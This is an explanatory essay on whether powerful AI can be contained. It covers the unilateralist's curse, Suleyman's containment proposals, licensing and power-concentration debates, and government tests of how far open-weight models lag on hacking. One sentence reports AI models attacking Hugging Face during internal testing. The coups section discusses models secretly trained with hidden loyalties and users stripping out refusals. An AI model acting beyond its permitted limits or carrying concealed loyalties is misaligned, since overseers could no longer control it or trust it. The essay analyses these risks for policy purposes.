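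Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They could share their reasoning first, ask themselves what they would have to be missing if everyone else thought the action was a mistake, or leave the decision to a vote or an existing institution, whatever they privately believe. In the paper's simulations, even a rule that the tallest person decides does fairly well, because one person's errors are as likely to be too cautious as too bold. Such a rule gives no protection if the tallest person has poor judgement, and the same is true of giving the decision to a single government agency.

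An obvious objection is that progress often depends on people who defy the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the rebels who turned out to be right and forget the others. They also suggest that the vote could include everyone the decision affects, and the public might well have sided with Ellsberg. Widening the vote makes the principle more attractive but much less definite, because whether a company should publish a model could then depend on whether the voters are the ten companies able to build it, the people who want to use it or the people it might harm.

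The curse also works in reverse. When any member of a group can block an action, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group acts too rarely. The UN talks on autonomous weapons had this problem, because a single state could stop an agreement that nearly everyone else wanted. If a developer needed approval from each of ten regulators, some useful and fairly safe models would never come out.

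### How risk grows with the number of holders

The same formula shows how the total risk grows as more people obtain a dangerous capability. This time p is the chance that a given holder causes a catastrophe within a year, whether on purpose or by accident. If p is 0.1%, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year with five holders is 1 − 0.999^5, or about 0.5%. With 1,000 holders it is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Over ten years, the chance rises to about 5% with five holders, and a catastrophe becomes almost certain with 1,000.

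These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured p for any AI capability. For GPT-2 it was presumably zero, in which case a billion holders would have been as safe as five. For 1,000 holders to be as safe as the five in the example, each would have to be about 200 times less likely to cause a catastrophe.

The calculation also assumes that p is the same for everyone. Suppose that 999 careful holders each have a yearly risk of 0.01%, and one reckless holder has a risk of 20%. The combined yearly risk is about 28%, but it falls below 10% without the reckless holder. In a case like this, checking who gets access matters more than keeping the number small, and a rule that admits only five holders could still admit the reckless one.

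The holders may not be independent either. If all 1,000 run copies of one model and the only danger is a hidden flaw in it, they might fail together or not at all. The chance of any catastrophe would then be back at 0.1%, but a catastrophe would happen in a thousand places at once. Dependence can also increase the risk. One attack may inspire others, as Bostrom expects after the first bombing in his nuclear example, and companies racing each other may take risks they would otherwise avoid. But a small early disaster could make everyone more careful.

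Finally, the formula ignores any good that additional holders do. Security teams can use a model to find software flaws and fix them before attackers exploit them. If such defences stopped nine out of ten attempts, the yearly risk from 1,000 holders would drop from 63% to about 9.5%. To reduce it to 0.5%, they would have to stop 199 out of 200. That may be achievable where defenders can install a software update quickly, but it is much harder with an engineered virus, because a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute.

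So the case for limiting access is strongest for capabilities where a single success does enormous damage and defence is slow, and weak for something like GPT-2. The formula also omits what five holders might do to everybody else with a capability only they have, which many critics of containment consider the greater danger.

### Suleyman's dilemma and the ten steps

*The Coming Wave* brought many of these concerns to a wider audience in 2023. Suleyman and Bhaskar call the task of keeping control over powerful technologies "the containment problem". They apply the term mainly to AI and synthetic biology, which develop quickly, have many uses, can operate with some autonomy and can affect whole societies.

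Suleyman believes that inventors lose control of their inventions early. Suleyman (2025), in *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave*, writes that the scientists who built the atomic bomb had no more power to prevent a nuclear war than Henry Ford had to prevent car accidents. In Roland Berger's *AI and society*, he said that technology "has never been contained", from stone tools to the printing press, and has always spread and improved. He said AI is driven by competition between states, huge financial rewards and an open research culture. He still insists that containment must be possible, "for all our sakes".

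Suleyman doesn't expect ordinary regulation to be enough. Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman’s The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI* reports that he describes citing the existing rules for cars, planes and medicines as "a simple way to shrug off the problem", because governments already have to cope with declining trust, inequality and polarised politics.

Suleyman's dilemma is that both openness and control could end badly. If powerful technologies spread freely, someone may cause a catastrophe. If governments try to prevent this by watching everyone, the result may be a dictatorship with better surveillance than any before it. Giving up on new technology would also do harm, since societies need it for medicine, energy and economic growth. Bostrom leaves open whether mass surveillance could be justified, but Suleyman considers it another kind of failure. He describes containment as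 a narrow path between catastrophe and dystopia that people will have to keep walking forever.

Suleyman and Bhaskar propose ten steps for staying on that path.

| What the steps act on | Steps | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Technical safety; audits | A safety research programme on the scale of Apollo, a reliable off switch, and access for outside testers who try to make systems fail |
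| Hardware | Choke points | Using the few suppliers of advanced chips, chipmaking machines and cloud computing to slow development and buy time |
| The people who build AI | Makers; businesses; culture | Developers who take responsibility for showing that their products are safe, companies that combine profit with a social purpose, and open discussion of failures |
| Governments | Government; alliances | Licences for the most advanced systems, records of the harm that technology does, a tax on automation, treaties and an international AI Audit Authority |
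| The public | Movements | Pressure on companies and governments to carry out the other steps |
| All of the above | Coherence | Making the separate measures support each other |

A few of these steps (choke points, licences and treaties) decide who gets powerful AI, while technical safety and audits mostly concern how a system behaves. The two kinds of measure also depend on each other. An off switch is useful on a company's own servers, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can remove it. The step on choke points is probably the most practical, because a handful of companies, including Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the toolmaker ASML, dominate the supply of advanced chips. Suleyman and Bhaskar present it as a way to buy time. Limiting the supply of chips makes new models harder to train but does little to stop people from copying existing ones.

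According to a review in Issues in Science and Technology, Suleyman spends about three-quarters of the book arguing that containment is not possible, and the policy proposals are its most problematic part. He says that containment must be possible, but he doesn't show that it is. The terrible consequences of failure are a reason to try, but they don't show that trying will work. His ten steps would also need the cooperation of governments he considers too weak and distracted to regulate AI well. Still, some of the steps would be useful even if the rest failed. For example, outside testing could find a dangerous fault in a model even without a treaty.

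### The calls for licences in 2023

OpenAI's leaders made similar proposals the same year. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a government agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw a licence from a company that broke safety standards. Later that month Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an international authority for superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would inspect the most advanced projects, require audits and restrict deployment. Less capable models, including open-source ones, would not need licences or audits.

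Suleyman also supported a more modest idea, an international panel of experts that would inform governments about AI, as another panel does for climate change. He and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called for it in October 2023. Such a panel could warn about a dangerous model but could not stop anyone from releasing it. A licensing system would let a government refuse permission, so the company would no longer make the final decision on deployment.

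Licensing only the most capable models would exempt most developers, but the boundary would be hard to maintain. Suppose a law requires a licence for any model at least as capable as one that costs $100 million to train today. If the cost of matching that model fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, as Karpathy calculated for GPT-2, it would be about $1 million after five years. The agency would then have to license and inspect far more developers, or raise the threshold and let the older capability spread. Raising the threshold would be sensible if defences had improved in the meantime, but otherwise the licences would only have delayed the danger.

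By 2024 Clark opposed requiring licences for AI development, partly because governments rarely give up powers once they have them. He still supported another idea from OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, that governments should monitor how AI capabilities develop and spread. Governments would need this monitoring to set a sensible licensing threshold, and it would be useful even if they didn't require licences.

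### What earlier attempts at control achieved

Suleyman's claim that technology has never been contained is too strong if containment can be partial. Nuclear weapons are the obvious counterexample, and his book discusses them as a possible exception. By Bostrom's count, only nine states had them 73 years after Hiroshima, and as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had one. Suleyman credits treaties and other efforts against proliferation with part of this. But those efforts were much easier because a bomb needs material that is difficult and expensive to produce.

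Control did much less to restrain the states that already had the technology. The American monopoly lasted four years, and without the help of spies the Soviet Union would probably have needed only another year or two to end it. The two superpowers then built arsenals that peaked at a combined total of about 70,000 warheads. So nonproliferation worked fairly well, but containment in Suleyman's sense, which includes being able to close a technology down, did not.

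Keeping the knowledge secret was harder than guarding the material. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked. Then staff at the magazine *The Progressive*, who thought nuclear secrecy left policy to a small elite, pieced the mechanism together and published it. Bostrom and colleagues use this as an example of people acting alone on a decision that affects everybody. No private group has built a hydrogen bomb since, because the description is useless without the material and industry to build one.

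Biologists controlled a new technique for a while without any such physical barrier. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until February 1975, when scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines for continuing. It probably helped that the researchers formed a fairly small community and that the pause was temporary. They were also asking each other to wait, and did not plan to keep the technique for themselves.

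US export controls on encryption show how attempts to control dangerous software can fail. Until the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting messages, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. MIT Press published the program's code as a book, which readers abroad could scan back into a computer. Online businesses needed strong encryption to protect payments, and by 2000 the government had lifted most of the restrictions. The controls failed because copying the software cost nothing, programmers in other countries could write their own versions, and law-abiding people had good reasons to want strong encryption.

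AI resembles nuclear technology while a company is training a leading model. Training requires scarce chips from a few suppliers, large buildings and a lot of electricity, so governments can find out who is doing it and interfere. Once the model is trained, its weights are more like PGP. In one respect they are even harder to control than the hydrogen bomb's design, because the expensive work is already done and many of the models people download run on ordinary hardware. AI also has enormous commercial demand, which helped defeat the encryption controls, and its developers are too numerous and competitive to settle the matter among themselves as the microbiologists did.

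AI also differs from uranium enrichment in that the cost of training a model to a given capability can fall 600-fold in seven years. Even well-run controls on training would therefore hold back any particular capability only for a limited time, and only while the companies that already have it keep their model weights secure.

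## From 2023: the objection that control concentrates power

In February 2023 Meta offered researchers a language model called LLaMA, including its weights, and decided on each application separately. The restriction lasted about a week, until somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan in early March. Copies spread as torrents, which people download from one another instead of from a central site. Someone proposed adding the link to Meta's own page for its research code, CyberScoop reported. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

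Other leading developers restricted access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic offered GPT-4 and Claude 2 only as hosted services, and DeepMind did not release Chinchilla. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) attributes such decisions partly to worries about misuse and partly to commercial competition.

Supporters of control could take the leak as a reason to guard weights better, and critics could answer that restrictions bind only the people who respect them. But many critics had a more basic objection, that even effective restrictions would do harm by concentrating power over AI in a few companies, governments or people. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan wrote in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that the history of technology suggests the people who control a technology are a greater risk than the technology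 itself.

This objection combines three claims that need different answers. Regulation might protect the leading companies from competitors. Those companies might become too powerful for anyone to hold to account. And a state able to enforce containment might use the same surveillance and force against its own citizens.

### Rules that protect the leading companies

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry. AI regulation is vulnerable to it because the companies know far more about their models than officials do. When Sam Altman asked Congress in 2023 for an agency that would license the most capable models, he was proposing a barrier to entry that OpenAI could easily afford. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* describes a licence as inherently anti-competitive.

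This could happen even if the regulator treated everyone alike. Suppose the tests, lawyers and paperwork for a licence cost $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion, but 50% for one that brings in $10 million. Investors may then avoid the small company, even if its model is safe.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argued at length against licensing in Howard (2023), *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He was responding to a white paper, many of whose authors had connections to OpenAI or Google, that proposed safety standards and possibly licences for frontier models. In his view, an unelected licensing board that decides who may build the most powerful technology in the world could become the most powerful group in the world, and people who want power would then try to join it.

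In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly accused Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for regulatory capture, and warned that if they succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI. LeCun expected people to get most of their information through AI assistants one day, and wanted these to be as varied as a free press. He also thought fears of AI wiping out humanity were baseless, so he saw very little to gain from restrictions.

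Motives are a poor test here, because Meta also had a commercial interest in its position. Seger and colleagues point out that a company can gain influence by publishing a model, because it can build other people's improvements into its own products and hire engineers who already know its tools. A better test is whether a newcomer that meets the safety conditions can get permission at a price it can afford. Exempting cheaper models helps small developers at first, but the burden falls on them just as they become serious rivals to the leading companies. A regulator could reduce that burden, for example by paying for the tests with a levy on the largest companies. The risk of capture is therefore a good reason to design a licence carefully, and perhaps to do without one where the danger is small, but it does not show that every restriction must serve the leading companies.

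### What a few companies could do with the full model

Howard worried mainly about the difference between owning a powerful model and using it through a service. The owner can retrain the model for any task, study its internal workings and remove its restrictions, while everyone else can do only what the service allows. The owner can also use the model to build a better one, so the gap may grow. And if most people read, write and search through that model, the company that controls it can influence what they believe.

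Howard also argued that controls on models could not work, since weights are easy to copy and people will use bribery, blackmail or hacking to get them. This seems to conflict with his fear of concentration, because no company keeps an exclusive advantage if everyone can obtain the weights. His answer is that criminals, spies and organisations rich enough to train their own models would have full access, while the law-abiding public would have only the restricted service. That is consistent, but it depends on how leaks happen. LLaMA spread within days from a few researchers to anyone who could use a torrent, whereas a foreign intelligence service that stole a model would have good reason to keep it to itself.

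Some of this power exists even without theft or a future superintelligence. As Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, the developer of a closed model alone decides which behaviour is acceptable for all its users. Users of an open-weight model can choose differently. Closed models can also make many organisations dependent on the same few suppliers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of companies' use of language models through APIs, and warns that a failure at one of them could affect many businesses at once.

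Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made these concerns part of a business case in July 2024. His essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* accompanied Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion weights. Zuckerberg wrote that Apple's rules had long limited what Meta could build for phones, and that he did not want to depend similarly on a competitor's AI. He argued that other companies would also want models they could adapt, run on their own machines and keep using whatever the supplier decided. He added that closing American models would not keep them from China, because spies could steal a file that fits on a thumb drive. Universities and small businesses, he wrote, would miss out.

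Zuckerberg argued that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to keep malicious users in check. In doing so, he conceded a lot to people who doubt that open weights spread power. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips and a university with 100 download the same model. The company can run about a thousand times as many copies to search for new drugs, write software or flood a political debate, so it has far more power even though both have the same weights.

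Kapoor and colleagues broadly favour openness but expect it to do little about concentration in the markets for chips and computing. They estimate that training the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of processor time, worth about $6 million at early 2024 prices. Publishing the weights spared other developers that expense, which helped them compete in selling products built on the models, but it did not give them the means to train the next generation. Seger and colleagues similarly conclude that openness spreads control over how people apply models much more than control over the direction of the most advanced research.

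The company can also choose not to release the weights of its next model. A year after his essay, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it open-sourced (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). Businesses that had built on Llama would keep their copies but had no right to its successor.

Seger and colleagues propose ways to get many of the benefits of openness without publishing the weights of the most dangerous models. They accept that open-source software has done far more good than harm so far. But they argue that AI differs from ordinary software, because flaws take longer to find and fix and nobody can make users install the corrected version. As alternatives they suggest:

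- research interfaces that let outside scientists examine and retrain a model on the developer's computers;
- downloads for recipients whose identity, plans and funding the developer has checked;
- an independent body that decides which researchers get access, so that companies cannot favour friendly ones;
- public deliberation or democratically chosen boards for major decisions, including whether to release a model.

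These would do a lot to allow outside research but less to make users independent. A hospital with a vetted copy on its own machines could keep working during a dispute between the developer and the government, but a hospital with a research account could lose access overnight, as Anthropic's customers did with Fable 5 in June 2026. Seger and colleagues also warn of "independence by permissions", where academics do careful work but the developer decides what they can study. An outside body with real authority over access would help, but a company has little reason to create one voluntarily.

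### What a state would need to enforce containment

Even a government that wanted to treat every company fairly would have to find out who was training powerful models. Howard believed that people could train them by linking ordinary gaming computers over the internet. If so, inspecting data centres would not be enough. He quoted the AI policy researcher Yo Shavit, who proposed monitoring AI chips but wrote that complete enforcement would mean "surveilling and policing individual citizens' use of their personal computers". Shavit considered that ethically unacceptable, but Howard argued that nothing less would work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, had proposed air strikes on unauthorised data centres, and Howard thought effective enforcement would lead to such measures.

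Bostrom similarly admitted that his "High-tech Panopticon" could help a despotic government survive. A government could misuse such a system while still using it for its original purpose, because software that detects someone assembling a weapon could also detect people organising a strike. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes this as a trade-off in which a government gains control at its citizens' expense. It adds that everyone can lose control at once, so weakening the government would not automatically make the public more powerful.

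How much surveillance containment needs depends largely on the cost of training a dangerous model. As long as only a few huge data centres can train one, inspectors need to monitor only those. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* argues that this will not last, because the cost of a given capability keeps falling and monitoring would have to become increasingly intrusive. At the rate Karpathy calculated for GPT-2, matching a model that costs $100 million today would cost about $10,000 after ten years, which many individuals could afford.

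The objection is therefore weak against temporary monitoring of the largest data centres, but strong against a promise to keep a capability rare forever. Governments can avoid most of the problem by accepting in advance that controls on training will end, and by using the time until then to prepare defences. But if there were still no defence against a capability after ten years, governments would have to choose between catastrophe and a surveillance state, the choice Suleyman hopes to avoid.

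Howard's alternative was to regulate the use of AI rather than its development. People who cause harm would be liable for it, operators would have to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and governments would protect the places where an attack could do the most damage. He wrote that securing every machine that can print DNA would be a big job, but much smaller and less intrusive than restricting every computer.

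Much of this is useful whatever one thinks of containment. But liability does not deter someone who expects to die in the attack, and no court could compensate the victims of a pandemic. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, which is evidence against Howard's claim that developing a model cannot be harmful because models do nothing until someone uses them. If testing counts as use, then rules on use would have to apply inside the laboratory, and they would closely resemble the regulation of development that Howard opposed.

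### Seizing power with fewer accomplices

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, took the fear of concentrated power further in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize a country has so far needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a leader would need far fewer willing people.

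The paper identifies three developments that would make this easier. Leaders might replace human staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. Someone at a developer might secretly train a model to serve a particular person, and the loyalty might persist when governments and armies use the model or build others with its help. Or a small group might have exclusive access to AI abilities such as planning a campaign or breaking into military computers. Either a head of state or the head of an AI company could do any of these things.

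From this starting point, Davidson and colleagues argue for several controls rather than for open weights. They recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, let independent experts search for secret loyalties, and protect their systems well enough that nobody can insert one. They also want developers to share powerful capabilities with several independent institutions, and governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier. They advise against merging AI development into a single national project unless other dangers make it necessary.

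Publishing the weights would partly help, by ending exclusive access and letting many more people look for hidden loyalties. But it would also let a general with a data centre train away the model's refusal to take part, which might have been the last obstacle to a coup once the soldiers were gone. A hosted model can keep refusing as long as its provider does, but that protection also disappears if the provider is planning the coup or the government has taken over the provider. Davidson and colleagues would therefore divide control among several bodies instead of giving it to everyone or to one trusted guardian.

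Hadshar has since warned that slower changes could be just as dangerous as a coup. Wealth might become more concentrated, and the public might find it harder to understand what is going on. Searching models for secret loyalties would do little about either.

### Marginal risk, step by step

These arguments about power don't establish how much harm a given release would do. Kapoor and colleagues, 25 researchers including some from universities, Meta and Hugging Face, argued that the debate had often skipped this question. A study might show that an open model can describe dangerous viruses but not check whether the same facts are on Wikipedia. The group focused on marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with existing tools or a closed model.

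Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment into six steps. They apply these to sexually explicit images that people fabricate of others without consent:

1. **Identify the threat.** The makers are mostly individuals and online groups, who target people they know as well as public figures.
2. **Establish the risk without open models.** People had used Photoshop for this for years, and simpler AI tools existed too. One bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women.
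3. **Examine the existing defences.** Websites can take the images down, and the charity-run service Stop NCII coordinates removals across platforms. The software itself runs on ordinary devices and is already everywhere.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Users can retrain an open image model to depict a particular person. Once somebody shares that version, using it takes much less skill than Photoshop. A closed service can block such requests, while users of open models can easily get round the safeguards, and real victims have already suffered as a result.
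5. **Ask how easily society could defend itself.** Many of the models run on a phone or laptop, so trying to withdraw them is generally hopeless. Platforms can still remove versions made for this purpose, and legislators can punish people who create or distribute the images, though anonymous and encrypted channels make enforcement difficult.
6. **State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.** Even if future models have excellent safeguards, people will go on misusing the ones already released.

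They conclude that open models add considerable risk here and that good defences are hard to find. Using the same steps, they judged the added risk low for software that searches for security flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use AI to find and repair the flaws first. But that judgement dates from February 2024 and assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence, so much more capable models would need a new assessment.

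Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that six left out or only partly covered at least one step. None of those six could show by itself that open models had increased the risk, though this does not make the studies wrong. The missing evidence also does not show that open models added no risk.

How risky a release seems depends on what it is compared with. Suppose each new open model makes a certain attack 10% more likely to succeed than the previous one did. Each release seems to add little risk, but after ten releases the attack is about 2.6 times as likely to succeed. An assessor should therefore also compare the risk after a release with the risk at a fixed earlier date, or with the risk if developers had kept the whole series closed. The framework allows for such comparisons but does not specify which to use.

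Kapoor and colleagues accept that their method is not enough to determine whether a model should be published, because it does not include a comparison of the risks with the benefits, such as spreading power, and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. They also leave out scenarios in which AI takes over. Someone who fears concentrated power more than fraud could accept every figure in an assessment and still want the model released.

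### Two American decisions in 2024

In October 2023, President Biden ordered a US government review of open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, carried it out. NTIA received 332 comments and considered whether to restrict open weights, promote them, or monitor the risks while preparing to act. It chose monitoring in its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published in July 2024. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future.

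The agency acknowledged that users can remove an open model's safeguards and share the altered version. It noted that the French company Mistral had published a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls it. But the agency also said that open weights brought in smaller developers and weakened the market power of the largest ones. It therefore recommended that the government set thresholds for action, support research, require audits where appropriate and measure how long open models take to match the leading closed ones.

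NTIA admitted that, under this plan, evidence of danger might appear only after someone had developed or released the dangerous model. Measuring how far open models trail closed ones would help. If the lag is nine months, officials who find a dangerous ability in a closed model have about nine months to decide whether anyone should publish an open model with a similar ability. To get that much time, they need early access to the best closed models, and the companies control that access.

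In August 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers to give safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm, and to be able to turn off models under their direct control. In an analysis for the California State Assembly, a committee assured open-source developers that they would not have to be able to turn off models other people had downloaded. This limit made the requirement possible to meet, but it also meant that the bill offered no way to stop a published model.

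Opponents sometimes exaggerated the burden on developers. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* describes the common complaint that developers would have to guarantee that no use of a model could cause a catastrophe. When researchers at Caltech made this objection, the bill required only "reasonable assurance", which explicitly did not mean full certainty.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29 (Newsom, 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). He objected to choosing which models to regulate by their cost, because a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous and the public could gain a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and would have applied strict standards to even the most basic tasks if a large model performed them. Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about actual risks.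 But he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and thought it might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

The point about small models is a fair criticism of the threshold, though it could equally support adding a test of dangerous capabilities. The point about settings applies better to a system built for one job than to a general model, which the same customer can use both to summarise emails and to search for security flaws. Newsom did not mention concentration of power in the message, though he did mention that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and he worried about curtailing innovation.

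The dispute also complicates the story of regulatory capture. OpenAI opposed the bill (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*), although its chief executive had asked for licences the year before. A company can want a national licence and still oppose state liability, so OpenAI may still have been trying to shape the rules in its favour. But its opposition shows that leading companies may resist regulation that covers them and exempts most of their smaller competitors. In this case, the companies influenced government by preventing a rule.

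### Making the controllers answerable

Of the three claims, the one about unaccountable power holds up best. Careful design can limit regulatory capture, and surveillance of the whole population is unnecessary as long as training needs huge data centres. But a company or state with exclusive control of a powerful model may be able to use it against people who have no say in its use. Better alignment does not remove this danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes the similar view that neither concentrating AI nor spreading it is automatically safe, and that the result depends on institutions, accountability and whether people can contest decisions.

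Published criteria would make it harder for officials to favour a friend or punish a critic. A rule might bar developers from publishing a model's weights if testers find that the model substantially helps a beginner make a biological weapon. A new company could then test its own model before asking investors for money, and the leading companies would have to meet the same standard. Some test details would have to stay secret for safety, but officials could usually publish their reasons for refusing a model.

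Courts would enforce the criteria. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic no details when it restricted the company's models in June 2026. A judge could require the department to explain its order, in private if necessary, and could lift the order if it lacked evidence. Emergency orders might take effect immediately but expire after 30 days unless a court renewed them. The expiry date would also address Clark's worry that governments rarely give up powers they have gained.

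Several overseers are harder to corrupt than one. Suppose each has a 10% chance of coming under the control of the company or leader it should restrain. With three independent overseers deciding by majority, at least two would have to be captured, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. But if one president can appoint and dismiss all three, they may be captured together, and the risk is back near 10%. It would be better to divide oversight among, say, a regulator, a committee of the legislature and outside auditors whom neither of the others can dismiss. Majority voting would also avoid giving each of them a veto, which they could use to block useful models for no good reason.

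The same bodies need to oversee what governments and companies do with the models they keep for themselves. A licensing agency that checks only public releases would miss exclusive access, the problem that most worries Davidson and colleagues. Overseers would have to know which models exist, who may use them and what the largest users do with their computing power. Even then, legal safeguards depend on the government obeying its courts. Where a government does not, critics have good reason to oppose letting it decide who may have AI.

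## From 2025: evidence on whether the spread of AI can be controlled

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced the first well-known model of this kind, o1-preview, four months earlier and had kept its training method secret. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from a research group that measures AI progress, describes R1 as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. A week after the release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

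R1 came as a shock in large part because the United States had restricted exports of its best AI chips to China since October 2022, and many Americans assumed that this would keep Chinese developers well behind. Some concluded that the controls had failed, but R1 was a poor test of the rules as tightened in October 2023. DeepSeek had trained V3, the model underlying R1, on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the rules and could sell to China until that change. The much-quoted training cost of under $6 million covered only V3's final training run, not staff, earlier experiments or the purchase of the chips.

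The American lead also held up better than the stock market's reaction implied. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that R1 did not catch up with OpenAI's reasoning models on unusual machine-learning tasks, and that no other open model had done so 11 months after o1-preview. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, judged that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, security and cost (NIST, 2025). Still, DeepSeek had come close to matching the previous year's main advance within months, using second-best chips, and had then released the resulting model openly. Since then, people have mostly argued about how many months ahead American companies are.

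### How far behind open-weight models are

Most estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones measure the time between an open-weight model's release and the earliest date on which a closed model scored at least as well. Using this method, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a version of GPT-5 released 3.4 months earlier. Both scored about 51 on a general index of ability, but the best closed model available when GLM-5.2 was released, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

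The lag in months measures how long a capability stays exclusive, while the difference in points measures how much better the best closed model is. If progress becomes twice as fast, the same four-month lag corresponds to twice as many points. So both sides can be correct when one reports that open models are only months behind and the other reports that the best closed models are far ahead.

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score. The average lag on this index was three months, or 7 points, in October 2025, and four months, or 8 points, in Epoch AI's next estimate in May 2026. Small differences on the index mean little. For example, Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6, but its margin of error ran from 148 to 159, which includes GPT-5.5's score of 158.2.

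Government testers have concentrated on hacking, where open models' lag behind the frontier matters most for security. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also had them attack simulated company networks that had no active defenders. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a shorter lag on the short tasks than on the networks, which require long stretches of independent work. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its setup to get the best out of them.

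In the United States, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a range of abilities in April 2026 and estimated a longer lag than the others did. In December, AISI returned to the question with harder networks in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

| Published | Measured by | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
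| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open models since January, general ability | 4 months on average |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, general ability | 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking | About 5 months from Mythos 5's release to the open weights |

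The estimates differ on both the length of the lag and its trend. Epoch AI found that the general lag grew slightly, while AISI found that the lag in hacking shrank in the first half of 2026 but most recently concluded that the gap "has broadly held". A range of three to eight months fits all the estimates, and none supports a lead of years.

For a few days in July 2026, some analysts thought the US had hardly any AI lead over China left. The Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models in a ranking of website coding. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American leaders had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that the gap had closed to "a matter of weeks", quoted in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's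 *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

The two governments then tested K3's hacking ability, and their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) found a much bigger difference between K3 and the best American models. On average, K3 got through 17 of the 32 stages of a simulated network attack, while the American models got through 28.5. In a separate test of 41 known software flaws, the American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. Still, K3 finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and only a handful of closed models had ever finished it before. So a ranking for building websites was a bad guide to hacking ability, which governments might want to restrict.

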